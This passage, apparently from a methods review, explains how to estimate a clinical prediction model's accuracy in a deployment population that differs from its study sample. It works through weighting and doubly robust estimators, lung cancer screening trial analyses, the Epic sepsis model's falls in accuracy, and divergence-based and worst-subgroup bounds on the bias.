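Morrison and colleagues compared the estimators in the simulation described earlier, in which the same formula set the chance of being in the study and the chance of the outcome. Each of the 1,000 runs had 1,000 observations, about 61% of them study cases. They used two thirds of the study cases to fit the prediction model. To make a participation or outcome model wrong, they left out the squared terms. They also tried generalised additive models, which let the effect of each covariate follow any smooth curve.

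The spread in this table is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs, relative to that of the conditional loss estimator with a correct model.

| Estimator | Participation model | Outcome model | Bias | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | none | none | −12% | 0.88 |
| Weighting | right | none | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| Weighting | wrong | none | −2.9% | 1.03 |
| Conditional loss | none | right | 0.1% | 1.00 |
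| Conditional loss | none | wrong | −9.4% | 0.81 |
| Doubly robust | right | right | 0.0% | 1.05 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | right | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| Doubly robust | right | wrong | −0.2% | 1.05 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | wrong | −6.4% | 0.93 |
| Doubly robust | flexible | flexible | −1.1% | 1.17 |

The doubly robust estimator had a large bias only when both models were wrong. In that case it did worse than weighting with the same wrong participation model, so adding a bad loss model can make an estimate worse. The flexible version had little bias without requiring the researchers to know which terms belonged in the formulas, but its estimates varied the most from run to run.

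The simulation's conditions were fairly favourable to all three methods. The true formulas had no interactions between covariates, which suits generalised additive models. Everyone had at least a 40% chance of being in the study, so no study case should have counted for more than about 2.3 times as much as the average case. The same-outcome condition also held by design.

### What the weights cost

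A weighted average is less precise than an ordinary one, because a few cases with large weights have a large influence on it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ o(xᵢ))² / Σ o(xᵢ)².

In the two-group example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, half the actual sample size. The real loss of precision is slightly larger because the formula ignores that the model's errors vary more among the older patients, who have the large weights. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.4 points either way around the 14%, compared with 1.7 points around the naive 8%, but only the wider interval contains the true error rate.

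The estimate loses precision quickly as overlap shrinks. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 trial participants are older. Each then has a weight of 30, the effective sample size is 55, and each error the model makes on an older participant adds three percentage points to the estimated error rate. The model makes four such errors on average, but in about 40% of trials it would make at most two or at least six. The estimate would then be at most 8% or at least 20%, even if the trial measured the error rate for younger patients exactly.

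The conditional loss estimator often looks more precise. In Morrison and colleagues' lung cancer application, the weighting estimator's standard error was 53% larger than the conditional loss estimator's. But the precision comes from the loss model, which uses common cases to predict the loss for rare ones. Where the study has almost no cases, the loss model is extrapolating, and the analyst can't tell this from the confidence interval.

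Analysts can check for thin overlap before estimating accuracy. In *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025) recommend looking at the distribution of overlap scores, which are the predicted probabilities of being a study case. Many scores close to 0 or 1 indicate poor overlap. They suggest limiting predictions to the region where overlap is adequate. Limiting an accuracy estimate in the same way makes it more stable, but it then applies to fewer people.

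Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues used their weights to fit a model rather than to estimate its accuracy. They predicted the financial literacy of students in Belgium's Walloon region from Flemish test results, and weighting made almost no difference to performance. They read this as a hint that the two regions don't differ much. That is weak evidence, since weighting also makes little difference when the model is flexible enough to fit the outcome well everywhere. They also note that weighting has no direct benefit for individual predictions.

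### When the clinic shares only averages

All the estimators so far need individual patients' covariates from the clinic, which privacy rules or commercial interests often prevent clinics from sharing. Steingrimsson and colleagues, in their 2024 work on combining several studies, said that methods using only summary figures would be useful. El-Hay and Yanover had already proposed one in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*. It reweights the patients a researcher has until their weighted statistics match those published for an outside sample.

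*Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) studies a form of reweighting called entropy balancing, which keeps the weights as close to equal as possible while making the study's weighted averages match those published for the target population. If the clinic reports only that 60% of its patients are older, entropy balancing gives older participants six times the weight of younger ones, as the odds did, and the estimated error rate is 14%. The paper estimates the average of an outcome, but the same method estimates a model's average loss if the analyst replaces each participant's outcome with their loss.

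Two populations can have the same averages but different error rates. Suppose a model errs on 25% of older smokers and 5% of everyone else. In the trial, half the participants are older, half smoke, and age and smoking are unrelated, so a quarter are older smokers and the error rate is 10%. In the clinic, half the patients are older and half smoke, but 40% are older smokers, so the error rate is 13%. Entropy balancing leaves the weights equal because the trial's averages already match the clinic's published averages, so the estimate stays at 10%.

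Entropy balancing gives the correct answer in large samples if either the average loss given the covariates or the logarithm of the density ratio is a linear function of the quantities whose averages the clinic published. Squared error usually depends on the squares of covariates too, so a published average age may not be enough without the standard deviation.

Sheng and colleagues also propose a method in which the analyst chooses the form of the density ratio, including any interactions, and estimates its coefficients from the published averages. The density ratio can have at most one more unknown coefficient than there are published averages. In their simulations, with 250 or 500 people behind the published averages, entropy balancing was biased whenever the density ratio contained an interaction, and larger samples didn't reduce the bias. The new method had little bias if the analyst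 had chosen the right form and some bias otherwise. They also provide a test of the chosen form, which works only if there are more published averages than are needed to estimate the coefficients.

### When the study is missing outcomes too

Hospital records often contain an outcome only for patients whose doctors ordered a test, as in the biopsy example. Ulichney and Coston extend the doubly robust estimator to this case. Each study case with a known outcome is weighted by the product of two numbers: how common such cases are in deployment relative to the study, and 1 divided by the chance that the study recorded the outcome. Suppose the trial recorded outcomes for every younger participant but only half of the older ones. Younger participants then get a weight of 0.5 and older ones a weight of 3 × 2 = 6. The weighted errors are 40 × 0.5 + 20 × 6 = 140, or 14% as before, but the effective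 sample size falls from 500 to about 260.

The weights and the loss are estimated with double machine learning, which fits the models on one part of the data, applies the doubly robust formula to the other part, and then swaps the parts. This stops the models from overfitting the cases they are used to correct.

The researchers tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They used real covariates but simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error. They made older patients more likely to have the outcome and less likely to have it recorded. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. Their estimator had the least bias at all three. Methods that corrected only for the difference in patients, or only for the missing outcomes, were biased, and so was a simple version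 that multiplied the weights without a loss model. At one hospital, though, the intervals were too wide to show which method had the lowest overall error.

With real laboratory results in place of simulated outcomes, the simple weighting version gave wide intervals. The estimates could not be checked against the true error, because nobody knows the results of tests that doctors didn't order. Like the biopsy correction, the method fails if doctors choose whom to test based on signs that nobody recorded. The covariates here were only demographics, admission details and the type of unit.

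### Collecting some outcomes from the clinic

None of these methods can correct for a failure of the same-outcome condition. In the example of unrecorded frailty, all three estimators give 14%, while the true error rate is 20%. In Ulichney and Coston's robustness tests, every estimator became more biased as outcomes in the deployment population differed more from those in the study.

Researchers can test the analysis by splitting a study into two parts and treating one as the study sample and the other as the deployment population. They estimate accuracy in the second part without using its outcomes, then check the estimate against those outcomes. Morrison and colleagues did this with trial data, and the adjusted estimates were close to the actual accuracy. This test can expose a bad participation model, but it can't show whether the same-outcome condition holds in a real clinic, because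 both parts come from the same trial.

Testing the same-outcome condition requires outcomes from the clinic, so it is often worth collecting some. If the clinic learns the outcomes of 500 randomly chosen patients and the true error rate is 14%, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 points either way. Weighting 1,000 trial participants gives a slightly wider interval, 3.4 points either way, and also requires the same-outcome condition and overlap between the trial and the clinic. With outcomes from 100 clinic patients, the interval is about 7 points either way, and with 2,000 it is about 1.5.

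The clinic can also use the sample to test the same-outcome condition. If frailty has raised the true error rate to 20%, the clinic would compare an estimate of about 20% from its own 500 patients with one of about 14% from the weighted trial. Because both estimates are uncertain, a standard test would detect the difference only about two times in three.

Measures other than the error rate can need many more patients. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) repeatedly drew samples from a large data set to see how well they estimated the c-index, calibration and other performance measures of six published models. It recommends at least 100 people who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. If 5% of the clinic's patients have the outcome, that means 2,000 to 4,000 patients. *External validation of clinical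 prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found that simulating the planned study gives a more reliable sample size than rules of thumb like this one, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explains how to calculate it.

The clinic also has to choose patients who represent the target population. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) calls for this, and for the same variables and outcome definition as in the development data. If the clinic uses only patients who come back for a follow-up visit, it introduces selection problems similar to those in the trial.

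A clinic that has covariates for all its patients and outcomes for a few can average the loss model over everyone, then correct the result using the patients whose outcomes it knows. This approach is called prediction-powered inference. How much it helps depends on how well the covariates predict the loss. In the two-group example, age only weakly predicts which predictions will be wrong, so adding the ages of 10,000 more patients to the 500 known outcomes would narrow the interval by about 2%.

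Local samples are more practical for diagnostic models than for models that predict ten years ahead, because a scan or laboratory test can determine the outcome within days.

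## How large has the bias been in real studies?

Lung cancer screening in the United States provides a detailed comparison between a naive estimate and an adjusted one. The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) compared chest X-rays with low-dose CT scans for early detection of lung cancer. From 2002 to 2004, investigators enrolled people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years (a pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year) and still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years.

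Steingrimsson and colleagues used this trial in their 2024 work on combining several studies. Their logistic regression predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. They fitted it to half of the 22,920 people in the X-ray arm who had complete records and six years of follow-up. They tested it on the other half together with 17,639 people from the X-ray arm of PLCO, the cancer screening trial whose participants died at less than half the expected rate.

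The deployment population was everyone in the United States who met NLST's entry criteria for age and smoking. Its covariates came from 219 people in the 2003–2004 round of NHANES, who represent about 8.5 million. The researchers flagged anyone whose predicted risk was above the threshold that maximized sensitivity plus specificity in the half of NLST used for fitting. The adjusted figures below come from the doubly robust estimator.

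| Measure | Trials, unadjusted | Eligible US adults, adjusted | Trial figure is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.613 | 0.841 | pessimistic |
| Specificity | 0.673 | 0.408 | optimistic |
| Positive predictive value | 0.097 | 0.111 | slightly pessimistic |
| Negative predictive value | 0.968 | 0.967 | about right |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.082 | optimistic |
| AUC | 0.700 | 0.689 | about right |

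The gaps in sensitivity, specificity and Brier score are far larger than the standard errors of the adjusted figures, which are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.005 respectively. The gap in AUC is smaller than the adjusted AUC's standard error of 0.016, so a reader who checked only the AUC would conclude that the trial figures also apply to the population where the model is used.

### How many people the model would flag

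The share of people who get lung cancer follows from the reported measures, because

odds of lung cancer = [PPV / (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − specificity) / sensitivity],

where PPV is the positive predictive value. For the trials this gives odds of 0.0574, or an incidence of about 5.4%. For eligible US adults it gives odds of 0.0879, or about 8.1%. With these two figures, the measures turn into counts of people.

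| Per 1,000 people | Trials | Eligible US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung cancer within six years | 54 | 81 |
| of these, flagged | 33 | 68 |
| No lung cancer | 946 | 919 |
| of these, flagged | 309 | 544 |
| All flagged | 342 | 612 |

A health service that used this model to choose people for scans would expect to scan about 2.9 million of the 8.5 million eligible people based on the trial figures, but about 5.2 million based on the adjusted figures. The model would also miss fewer cancers than the trials suggest, 13 per 1,000 people instead of 21.

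The covariates show why the model flags more people outside the trials.

| | NLST | PLCO | NHANES sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average age | 61.3 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| Average years smoked | 39.6 | 36.1 | 42.5 |
| Average pack-years | 55.5 | 57.0 | 60.6 |
| Diabetes | 9.3% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Heart disease or heart attack | 12.2% | 13.2% | 28.0% |
| High blood pressure | 35.2% | 35.3% | 45.8% |
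| Emphysema | 7.3% | 6.5% | 8.7% |
| Some college education | 55.5% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

The trial participants in the test data had smoked for about 37.5 years on average, five years less than the people in the survey. Diabetes and heart disease were about twice as common in the survey. Years of smoking probably contribute most to the difference in lung cancer risk. All three are inputs to the model, so people in the survey get higher predicted risks and more of them pass the fixed threshold. This raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, but the AUC can stay the same because the predictions rise both for people who will get cancer and for those who won't.

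Most of the gap in the Brier score comes from the higher incidence among eligible adults. A forecast that gave everyone their group's average risk would score 0.054 × 0.946 = 0.051 in the trials and 0.081 × 0.919 = 0.074 among eligible adults. The 0.023 difference is about four fifths of the model's gap of 0.028. *Assessing eligibility for lung cancer screening using parsimonious ensemble machine learning models* shows the same effect within a single group of people. In PLCO's X-ray arm, models predicting death from lung cancer within five years had Brier scores of about 0.008, and models predicting a diagnosis scored about 0.015, because diagnoses are more common than deaths.

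The model's Brier score was slightly worse than that of the average-risk forecast in both populations (0.054 against 0.051, and 0.082 against 0.074), so some of its predicted risks must have been wrong even in the trials. This may be because the researchers fitted it to NLST alone, while 61% of the test participants came from PLCO and had smoked for fewer years.

### How firm the lung cancer figures are

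Weighting gives a Brier score of 0.072 for eligible adults, modelling the outcome gives 0.084, and the doubly robust estimator gives 0.082. The trial's naive score of 0.054 is therefore between 24% and 35% too low, even if the same-outcome condition holds exactly.

The survey sample is a larger source of uncertainty. The trials supplied about 29,000 test cases, but the mix of covariates in the deployment population is estimated from 219 people. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* (Robertson, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) applied NLST's criteria to the 2010 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) and found 685 eligible people. Of these, 20.6% had diabetes, about the same as in NHANES, but only 17.9% had heart disease, compared with 28.0% in NHANES. The surveys took place in different years and may have defined heart disease differently, so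 sampling error is only one possible explanation for the gap.

Robertson and colleagues weighted NLST to match this second survey and estimated lung cancer death rates. In the X-ray arm, adjusting for demographics raised the rate from 312 to 352 deaths per 100,000 person-years. Adding smoking history left it at 352, and adding other illnesses raised it to 374. With their full adjustment, which also included education and marital status, the rate was 18% lower with CT than with X-ray, or 71 fewer deaths per 100,000 person-years. This implies a rate of about 390 in the X-ray arm.

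In the 2024 analysis, adjustment raised the rate of lung cancer deaths by about 25%, whereas in the NHANES analysis it raised the incidence of lung cancer by about 50%. If the true increase in incidence were 25%, the incidence would be 6.8%, and the average-risk forecast's Brier score would rise by 0.012 instead of 0.023. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2024 analysis started from NLST alone, without PLCO's shorter-term smokers, and counted deaths instead of diagnoses. Even so, the bias in the Brier score could plausibly be half of what the NHANES analysis suggests.

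An earlier analysis by Morrison and colleagues had a similar result. It used 25,825 people from NLST's CT arm and 189 from the 2009–2010 round of NHANES, with the same six-year outcome. The adjusted Brier scores were 0.052 with weighting and 0.049 with the other two estimators, all substantially higher than the naive estimate. The trial participants again differed from the survey sample, most in education and medical history. Among trial participants, 6.3% had not finished high school, compared with 36.2% in the survey, and 4.1% had a history of cancer, compared with 22.3%.

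These adjusted scores are well below the 0.082 of the X-ray analysis, although both teams described nearly the same deployment population. A forecast that gave everyone the average risk would score 0.049 at an incidence of about 5% and 0.082 at about 9%. The teams used different trial arms, survey rounds and covariates. Only the X-ray analysis included PLCO, and it kept only participants with six years of follow-up. If that rule dropped people who left or died without a diagnosis but kept everyone already diagnosed, the remaining data would overstate how common lung cancer is.

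Neither result could be checked against real outcomes, because NHANES did not follow its participants to see who developed lung cancer. Both results depend on the same-outcome condition, which researchers have since tested for NLST using a different outcome.

### Checking the adjustment against recorded deaths

The US government links NHIS to the National Death Index, so researchers can learn which survey participants died. In *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026) used these linked records to test the same-outcome condition. They applied NLST's criteria to the 2005 survey and found 951 people with complete data, of whom 153 died within six years.

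The researchers estimated the risk of death for each kind of participant in NLST's X-ray arm and averaged these risks over the people in the survey. They adjusted for 13 covariates, including age, smoking, education, diabetes, emphysema, heart disease and stroke. They compared the result with the deaths that occurred.

| | Deaths from any cause within six years |
| --- | --- |
| NLST participants | 6.8% |
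| Estimate for eligible US adults, adjusted for 13 covariates | 8.7% |
| Recorded among eligible US adults | 15.0% (95% confidence interval 12.9% to 17.1%) |

The adjustment closed 1.9 points of an 8.2-point gap, or about 23%. The survey participants had no lung screening and the trial participants had X-rays, but PLCO found that X-ray screening does not reduce mortality. The researchers conclude that the same-outcome condition failed. Part of the failure may come from eligibility, since the survey sample probably includes some people who were too ill to join the trial. The 2024 analysis notes that NHIS does not record everything that kept people out, such as needing oxygen at home.

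A model that gave everyone a 6.8% risk of death, the average in the trial, would have a Brier score of 0.063 in the trial, 0.080 according to the adjusted estimate, and 0.134 among the people in the survey. An analyst who adjusted the trial's score would report that the model does somewhat worse in the country at large, when its Brier score there is more than twice as high as in the trial.

A sensitivity analysis can also miss a gap of this size. The Coronary Artery Surgery Study used a range from half to twice the study's death rate. For NLST, the upper end of that range would have been 13.6%, below the recorded 15.0%.

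The failure may be smaller for lung cancer diagnoses than for deaths, as it was for breast cancer in the British ovarian cancer trial. But 2 Minute Medicine's *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* summarises a comparison of 16 lung cancer risk models in a diverse group of current and former smokers. All 16 underestimated risk for Black participants, and 15 underestimated it for White participants. One would expect this if the people in the studies used to build such models were healthier than other smokers, though the models may also leave out covariates that matter.

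### Falls in accuracy when outcomes were observed

Researchers can measure a fall in accuracy directly when they have outcomes from the new setting. A well-known recent example is the sepsis model sold by Epic, which makes electronic health record software for hospitals. From studies at three sites, Epic reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's AUC. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three later studies with a combined cohort of 922,754, and the pooled AUC was 0.65.

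The results varied greatly between hospitals. The review reports a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, which is the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in external validations from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, one of these validations, by Wong and colleagues, found an AUC of 0.63. At that hospital system, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven in eight of its alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%).

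Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The model still performed very differently across institutions and produced many false alerts. The paper advises each hospital to validate the model on its own patients.

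The AUC of another Epic model, which predicts unplanned readmission to hospital, fell much less. The review pooled five studies with a combined cohort of 145,595 and found an AUC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site. The table compares both models with the 104 cardiovascular models that Gulati and colleagues tested on clinical trial data. The last column gives the fall in AUC as a share of how far the original AUC was above 0.5.

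| | AUC first reported | AUC in later data | Share of the distance lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic sepsis model, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 42% to 55% |
| Epic readmission model | 0.73 | 0.70 | 13% |
| 104 cardiovascular models (medians) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 46% |

The cardiovascular models give the best idea of a typical fall in accuracy, because researchers who study a single model often choose one they already suspect has a problem. But this figure compares accuracy in the original data with accuracy in clinical trials, which tend to have a narrower mix of patients than ordinary care.

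A model can also keep its AUC while its predicted risks become wrong. The Brock model, developed on a Canadian screening study, estimates the probability that a nodule seen on a lung scan is cancer. Winter, Aberle and Hsu (2019), in *External validation and recalibration of the Brock model*, tested it on 7,879 nodules from NLST whose outcomes were known after two years. Its AUC was 0.905, but it overestimated the probability of cancer and separated cancerous from benign nodules poorly.

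Both findings can be true because few nodules are cancers, so a model that ranks nodules well can still flag many more benign ones than cancerous ones. Winter and colleagues updated three of the model's coefficients, which improved the predicted probabilities but raised the AUC only to 0.912.

Wrong predicted risks can make a model harmful even if it still ranks patients well. Some cardiovascular models risked being worse than no model in populations with a different rate of disease. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* reports that updating them for the new rate made harm less likely, and that models of flare-ups in obstructive lung disease behaved similarly. This update needs only the overall rate of the outcome in the new population, which is often available from registries or published statistics.

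### When the study was harder than practice

Some study samples make a model look worse than it is. Morrison and colleagues created one from NLST to test their estimators. Using participants who had a first CT scan, they built a model to predict whether the scan would be positive, as it was for 27.4%. They then randomly divided these participants into a study sample and a deployment population, giving those more likely to have a positive scan a slightly higher chance of being in the study.

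The study sample therefore had more people whose chance of a positive scan was close to 50%, which made its outcomes harder to predict. Across 1,000 such splits, the Brier score in the deployment population averaged 0.179, and the naive estimate was about 11% too high. All three adjusted estimates were within 0.002 of the true value.

The cardiovascular models probably also had a harder task in clinical trials than in practice. The fall of 0.12 in their median AUC overstates this bias, though, because some of the models' coefficients were wrong for the trial patients and overfitting had probably inflated some of the original AUCs.

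### How much comes from the mix of patients

Accuracy can fall from one hospital to another because the mix of patients differs, because patients with the same covariates have different outcomes, or because the hospitals define the outcome differently or treat patients differently.

A different definition of the outcome can change the AUC even when the patients and the model stay the same. Suppose a sepsis model has an AUC of 0.80 when doctors review every record. A second hospital identifies sepsis from billing codes, but a quarter of the patients with the code never had sepsis and otherwise resemble the patients without it. The model ranks those mislabeled patients above patients without the code only half the time, so the measured AUC is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.725. This drop of 0.075 is about half of the fall from 0.80 to the pooled 0.65 for Epic's model.

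The AUC also depends on how researchers count predictions. A sepsis model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay. Many researchers count each patient once, for example by using the highest prediction during the stay. If they counted every prediction instead, patients with long stays would have more weight, so two studies of the same model at the same hospital could report different AUCs. Treatment can also lower the AUC, by as much as 0.08 in the simulation by Pajouheshnia and colleagues.

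NLST and NHIS both recorded deaths, so the gap between them can be divided into two parts. The Brier score of the constant 6.8% forecast was 0.063 in the trial and 0.134 in the survey. Differences in the 13 covariates account for 0.016 of this increase, and differences in outcomes among people with the same covariates account for the other 0.054, or 77%. For the cardiovascular models, the mix of patients accounted for about half of the fall in AUC, and for nearly all of it in acute coronary syndrome. The share due to the mix of people therefore varies too much between applications to assume a typical value.

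These divisions depend on the order of the steps, which is why Cai and colleagues use a shared mix of cases. In the CT-arm analysis, people who had not finished high school were 6% of the trial and 36% of the survey sample. When the method is applied to education alone, they are 12% of the shared mix. Four fifths of the change in education therefore falls in the last step, which goes from the shared mix to the deployment mix and covers cases that were rare in the trial.

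If the model turned out to predict badly for less educated people, this result would favour collecting more data on them over reweighting the existing data. Reweighting the trial to match the survey on education alone would give each of its few less educated people about 5.7 times the average weight and cut the effective sample size by 60%.

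## How large can the bias be in principle?

The lung cancer analyses needed each person's covariates from a national survey, and their estimates still depended on an assumption that failed when researchers tested it on deaths. An analyst who has less information, or trusts that assumption less, can instead calculate the largest gap between the study loss and the deployment loss that is consistent with what they know.

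### Limits from the difference in case mix

If the same-outcome condition and overlap hold, the gap is minus the covariance, across the study, of the density ratio w and the conditional loss l. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and no correlation is outside the range from −1 to 1, so

|study loss − deployment loss| ≤ SD(w) × SD(l),

with both standard deviations taken over the study population. The square of SD(w) is the chi-square divergence between the two mixes of covariates:

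χ² = Σ p_study(x) × (w(x) − 1)².

χ² is zero when the trial and the clinic have the same mix of patients. In the two-group example, the weights are 0.5 and 3, so χ² = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. The error rates of 5% and 20% have a standard deviation of 0.06 over the trial's patients. The limit is √1 × 0.06 = 0.06, which equals the actual gap between the trial's 8% error rate and the clinic's 14%.

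The effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + χ², so an analyst who has already weighted the study can calculate the χ² divergence from it. Weighting the lung trial to match the survey on education alone cut the effective sample size by 60%, which makes χ² about 1.5. Education could therefore have biased the score by at most 1.2 times the standard deviation of the loss across education groups.

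A different limit uses the range of the conditional loss, which is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, 0.15 here. To match the clinic's age mix, a sample of 1,000 trial patients would need 400 younger people replaced with older ones. The fraction replaced, 0.4, is the total variation distance between the two mixes, which in general is half the sum of the absolute differences in each group's share. Each replacement changes the expected number of errors by at most 0.15, so the gap is at most 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves this limit for any number of groups. It also shows that the gap exactly equals the distance times the range times an alignment factor between −1 and 1.

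Both limits equal the actual gap here only because there are two groups, which makes the weights and the losses perfectly correlated. In the earlier example with easy, medium and hard cases, the actual gap was zero, but the standard-deviation limit is 1.3 percentage points and the range limit is 2.

Either limit can be the tighter one. In the simulation with the correct quadratic equation, the noise variance rose from 0 to 100 as X rose from 0 to 10. The part of the gap due to noise was 22.6, while the range limit for it is about 34 and the standard-deviation limit is 22.8. The range limit is tighter when a few cases have huge weights. Suppose one trial participant in 1,000 and one clinic patient in 20 have kidney failure, and the model's error rate is 5% for half the other patients and 25% for the rest. The weights have a standard deviation of 1.55, so the standard-deviation limit is over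 15 points. If the error rate for patients with kidney failure is also between 5% and 25%, the range limit is 1 point.

An analyst who knows the error rate for every kind of patient doesn't need a limit, because the covariance formula gives the gap itself. Limits help people who know less, such as a doctor reading a published validation. For the two-group example:

| Known about the model's error rate in the trial | How much higher it can be in the clinic |
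| --- | --- |
| 8% overall, with a standard deviation of 6 points across kinds of patient | 6 points |
| Between 5% and 20% for every kind of patient | 6 points |
| 8% overall, and no weight is above 3 | 16 points |
| Only that it is between 0% and 100% | 40 points |

The third row holds because no weight is above 3, so the clinic's error rate can't be more than 3 × 8% = 24%.

If the analyst knows only the loss's standard deviation, the limit can't be improved, because a loss that rises linearly with the weight reaches it. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) and *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) both state the identity behind this, that the chi-square divergence equals the largest value, over all functions of x, of the squared difference in means divided by the variance.

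### What the distance has to cover

The distances so far compare covariates, so the limits also need the same-outcome condition. A distance that compares outcomes as well removes that need. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses such a distance for audits that test a model on artificially generated cases. If an audit shows that the error rate on generated cases is within 1 point of 8%, and the generated cases are within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the real ones, then the real error rate is between 2% and 14%. Someone has to justify the 0.05 separately, which the paper warns may take a lot of data. A clinic without outcome data can't measure this distance.

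The paper also notes that a mismatch can have a larger effect on measures computed within a subgroup. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 study patients have a disease and the model finds 45 of them. If a clinic's patients differ only in that 20 of those 45 cases are replaced by cases the model misses, the model's error rate is 2 points higher there, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%.

### When some people could never have entered the study

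If the trial excluded everyone over 75 and they make up a tenth of the clinic's patients, the trial's data are consistent with the model being right for all of them or wrong for all of them. If weighting gives an error rate of 14% for the other 90%, the clinic's overall error rate is between 0.9 × 14% = 12.6% and 12.6% + 10% = 22.6%. The width of this range, 10 points, equals the excluded share, and a larger trial with the same exclusion can't reduce it. The chi-square divergence is infinite in this case, so the standard-deviation limit no longer constrains the bias.

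The uncertainty can be smaller for the Brier score, because the clinic can compute the model's predictions for the excluded patients. If the model gives each of them a 30% risk, each loss is either 0.09 or 0.49, so the overall score is uncertain by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. For a loss with no maximum, such as the squared error of a predicted hospital bill, the data give no upper limit on the average loss.

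Analysts can narrow the range only by assuming something about the people they never saw. Suppose a doctor is confident that the model errs on 20% to 40% of patients over 75. The overall error rate would then be between 14.6% and 16.6%. This range depends on the doctor's judgement, so a reader who doubts that judgement should use the wider one.

### The worst subgroup of a given size

Sometimes a developer doesn't know where people will use the model, and so has no deployment covariates either. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose reporting the highest average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the study population. Nobody has to name the subgroup in advance, because it consists of the kinds of case with the highest conditional loss, added from the highest loss down until they make up a fraction α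 of the population.

| Smallest subgroup allowed | Worst-case error rate in the two-group example |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | 8% |
| Half | 11% |
| A third | 14% |
| A fifth or less | 20% |

The worst-case rate at α is also an upper limit on the model's error rate in any population where no kind of case is more than 1/α times as common as in the study. The clinic's largest weight is 3, so α is 1/3 and the limit is 14%. The clinic's error rate equals this limit because its patients happen to be the worst possible mix with a largest weight of 3.

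A developer can also start from the highest error rate that users would accept and find the smallest α that meets it, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. If users accept 11%, the model's error rate is acceptable in any population where no kind of patient is more than twice as common as in the trial.

The calculation needs the average loss for each kind of case, but researchers observe only individual losses. If they took the 200 trial patients in every 1,000 with the largest losses, they would include all 80 errors and get a worst case of 40%, twice the true figure. Li and colleagues therefore fit a model on part of the data to predict the average loss for each kind of case. They use it to find the worst subgroup in the rest of the data, then correct the estimate with the actual losses there, much as the doubly robust estimator does.

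They applied the method to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between people. For subgroups of 5%, roughly the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, the squared error was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well as three other methods at every subgroup size, so the worst-case results don't justify replacing it with a more complicated method.

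A test on satellite images checked worst-case estimates against later data. Four models that classify land use were right on 59% to 61% of images from 2003 to 2013. A model that Li and colleagues call DenseNet IRM had the best average loss, but a model built on CLIP, a system pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, did best when each model was judged by its own worst subgroups. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time and DenseNet IRM 51%. On the images of Africa from those years, the figures were 38% and 31%. The worst cases ranked the models better than the averages did, although the method allows only for changes in the mix of images, and the images had probably changed in other ways too.

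A low score for the worst group may be the best any model can achieve, because outcomes are less predictable in some groups than in others. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) describes this as an obstacle to defining the worst case fairly. It also found that no special training method consistently beat ordinary training for patient subgroups. The 2026 paper that proves the range limit had more success when it adapted TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables of data, to five public data sets of non-medical records. On average, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean accuracy across groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. On US income data, worst-group accuracy rose by only about 4 points, and the mean fell slightly. When the groups' error rates are closer together, the same change in the mix of groups moves the overall score less.

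### Letting the outcomes shift

The limits on covariate mix do not cover unrecorded frailty, which raised the clinic's true error rate from 14% to 20%. To allow for it, an analyst can cap how far the odds of the outcome may differ between people with the same covariates in the two populations. The cap, γ, is usually set on the log-odds scale. A γ of 0.2 lets the odds in the deployment population range from 0.82 to 1.22 times the odds in the study, since e^−0.2 = 0.82 and e^0.2 = 1.22.

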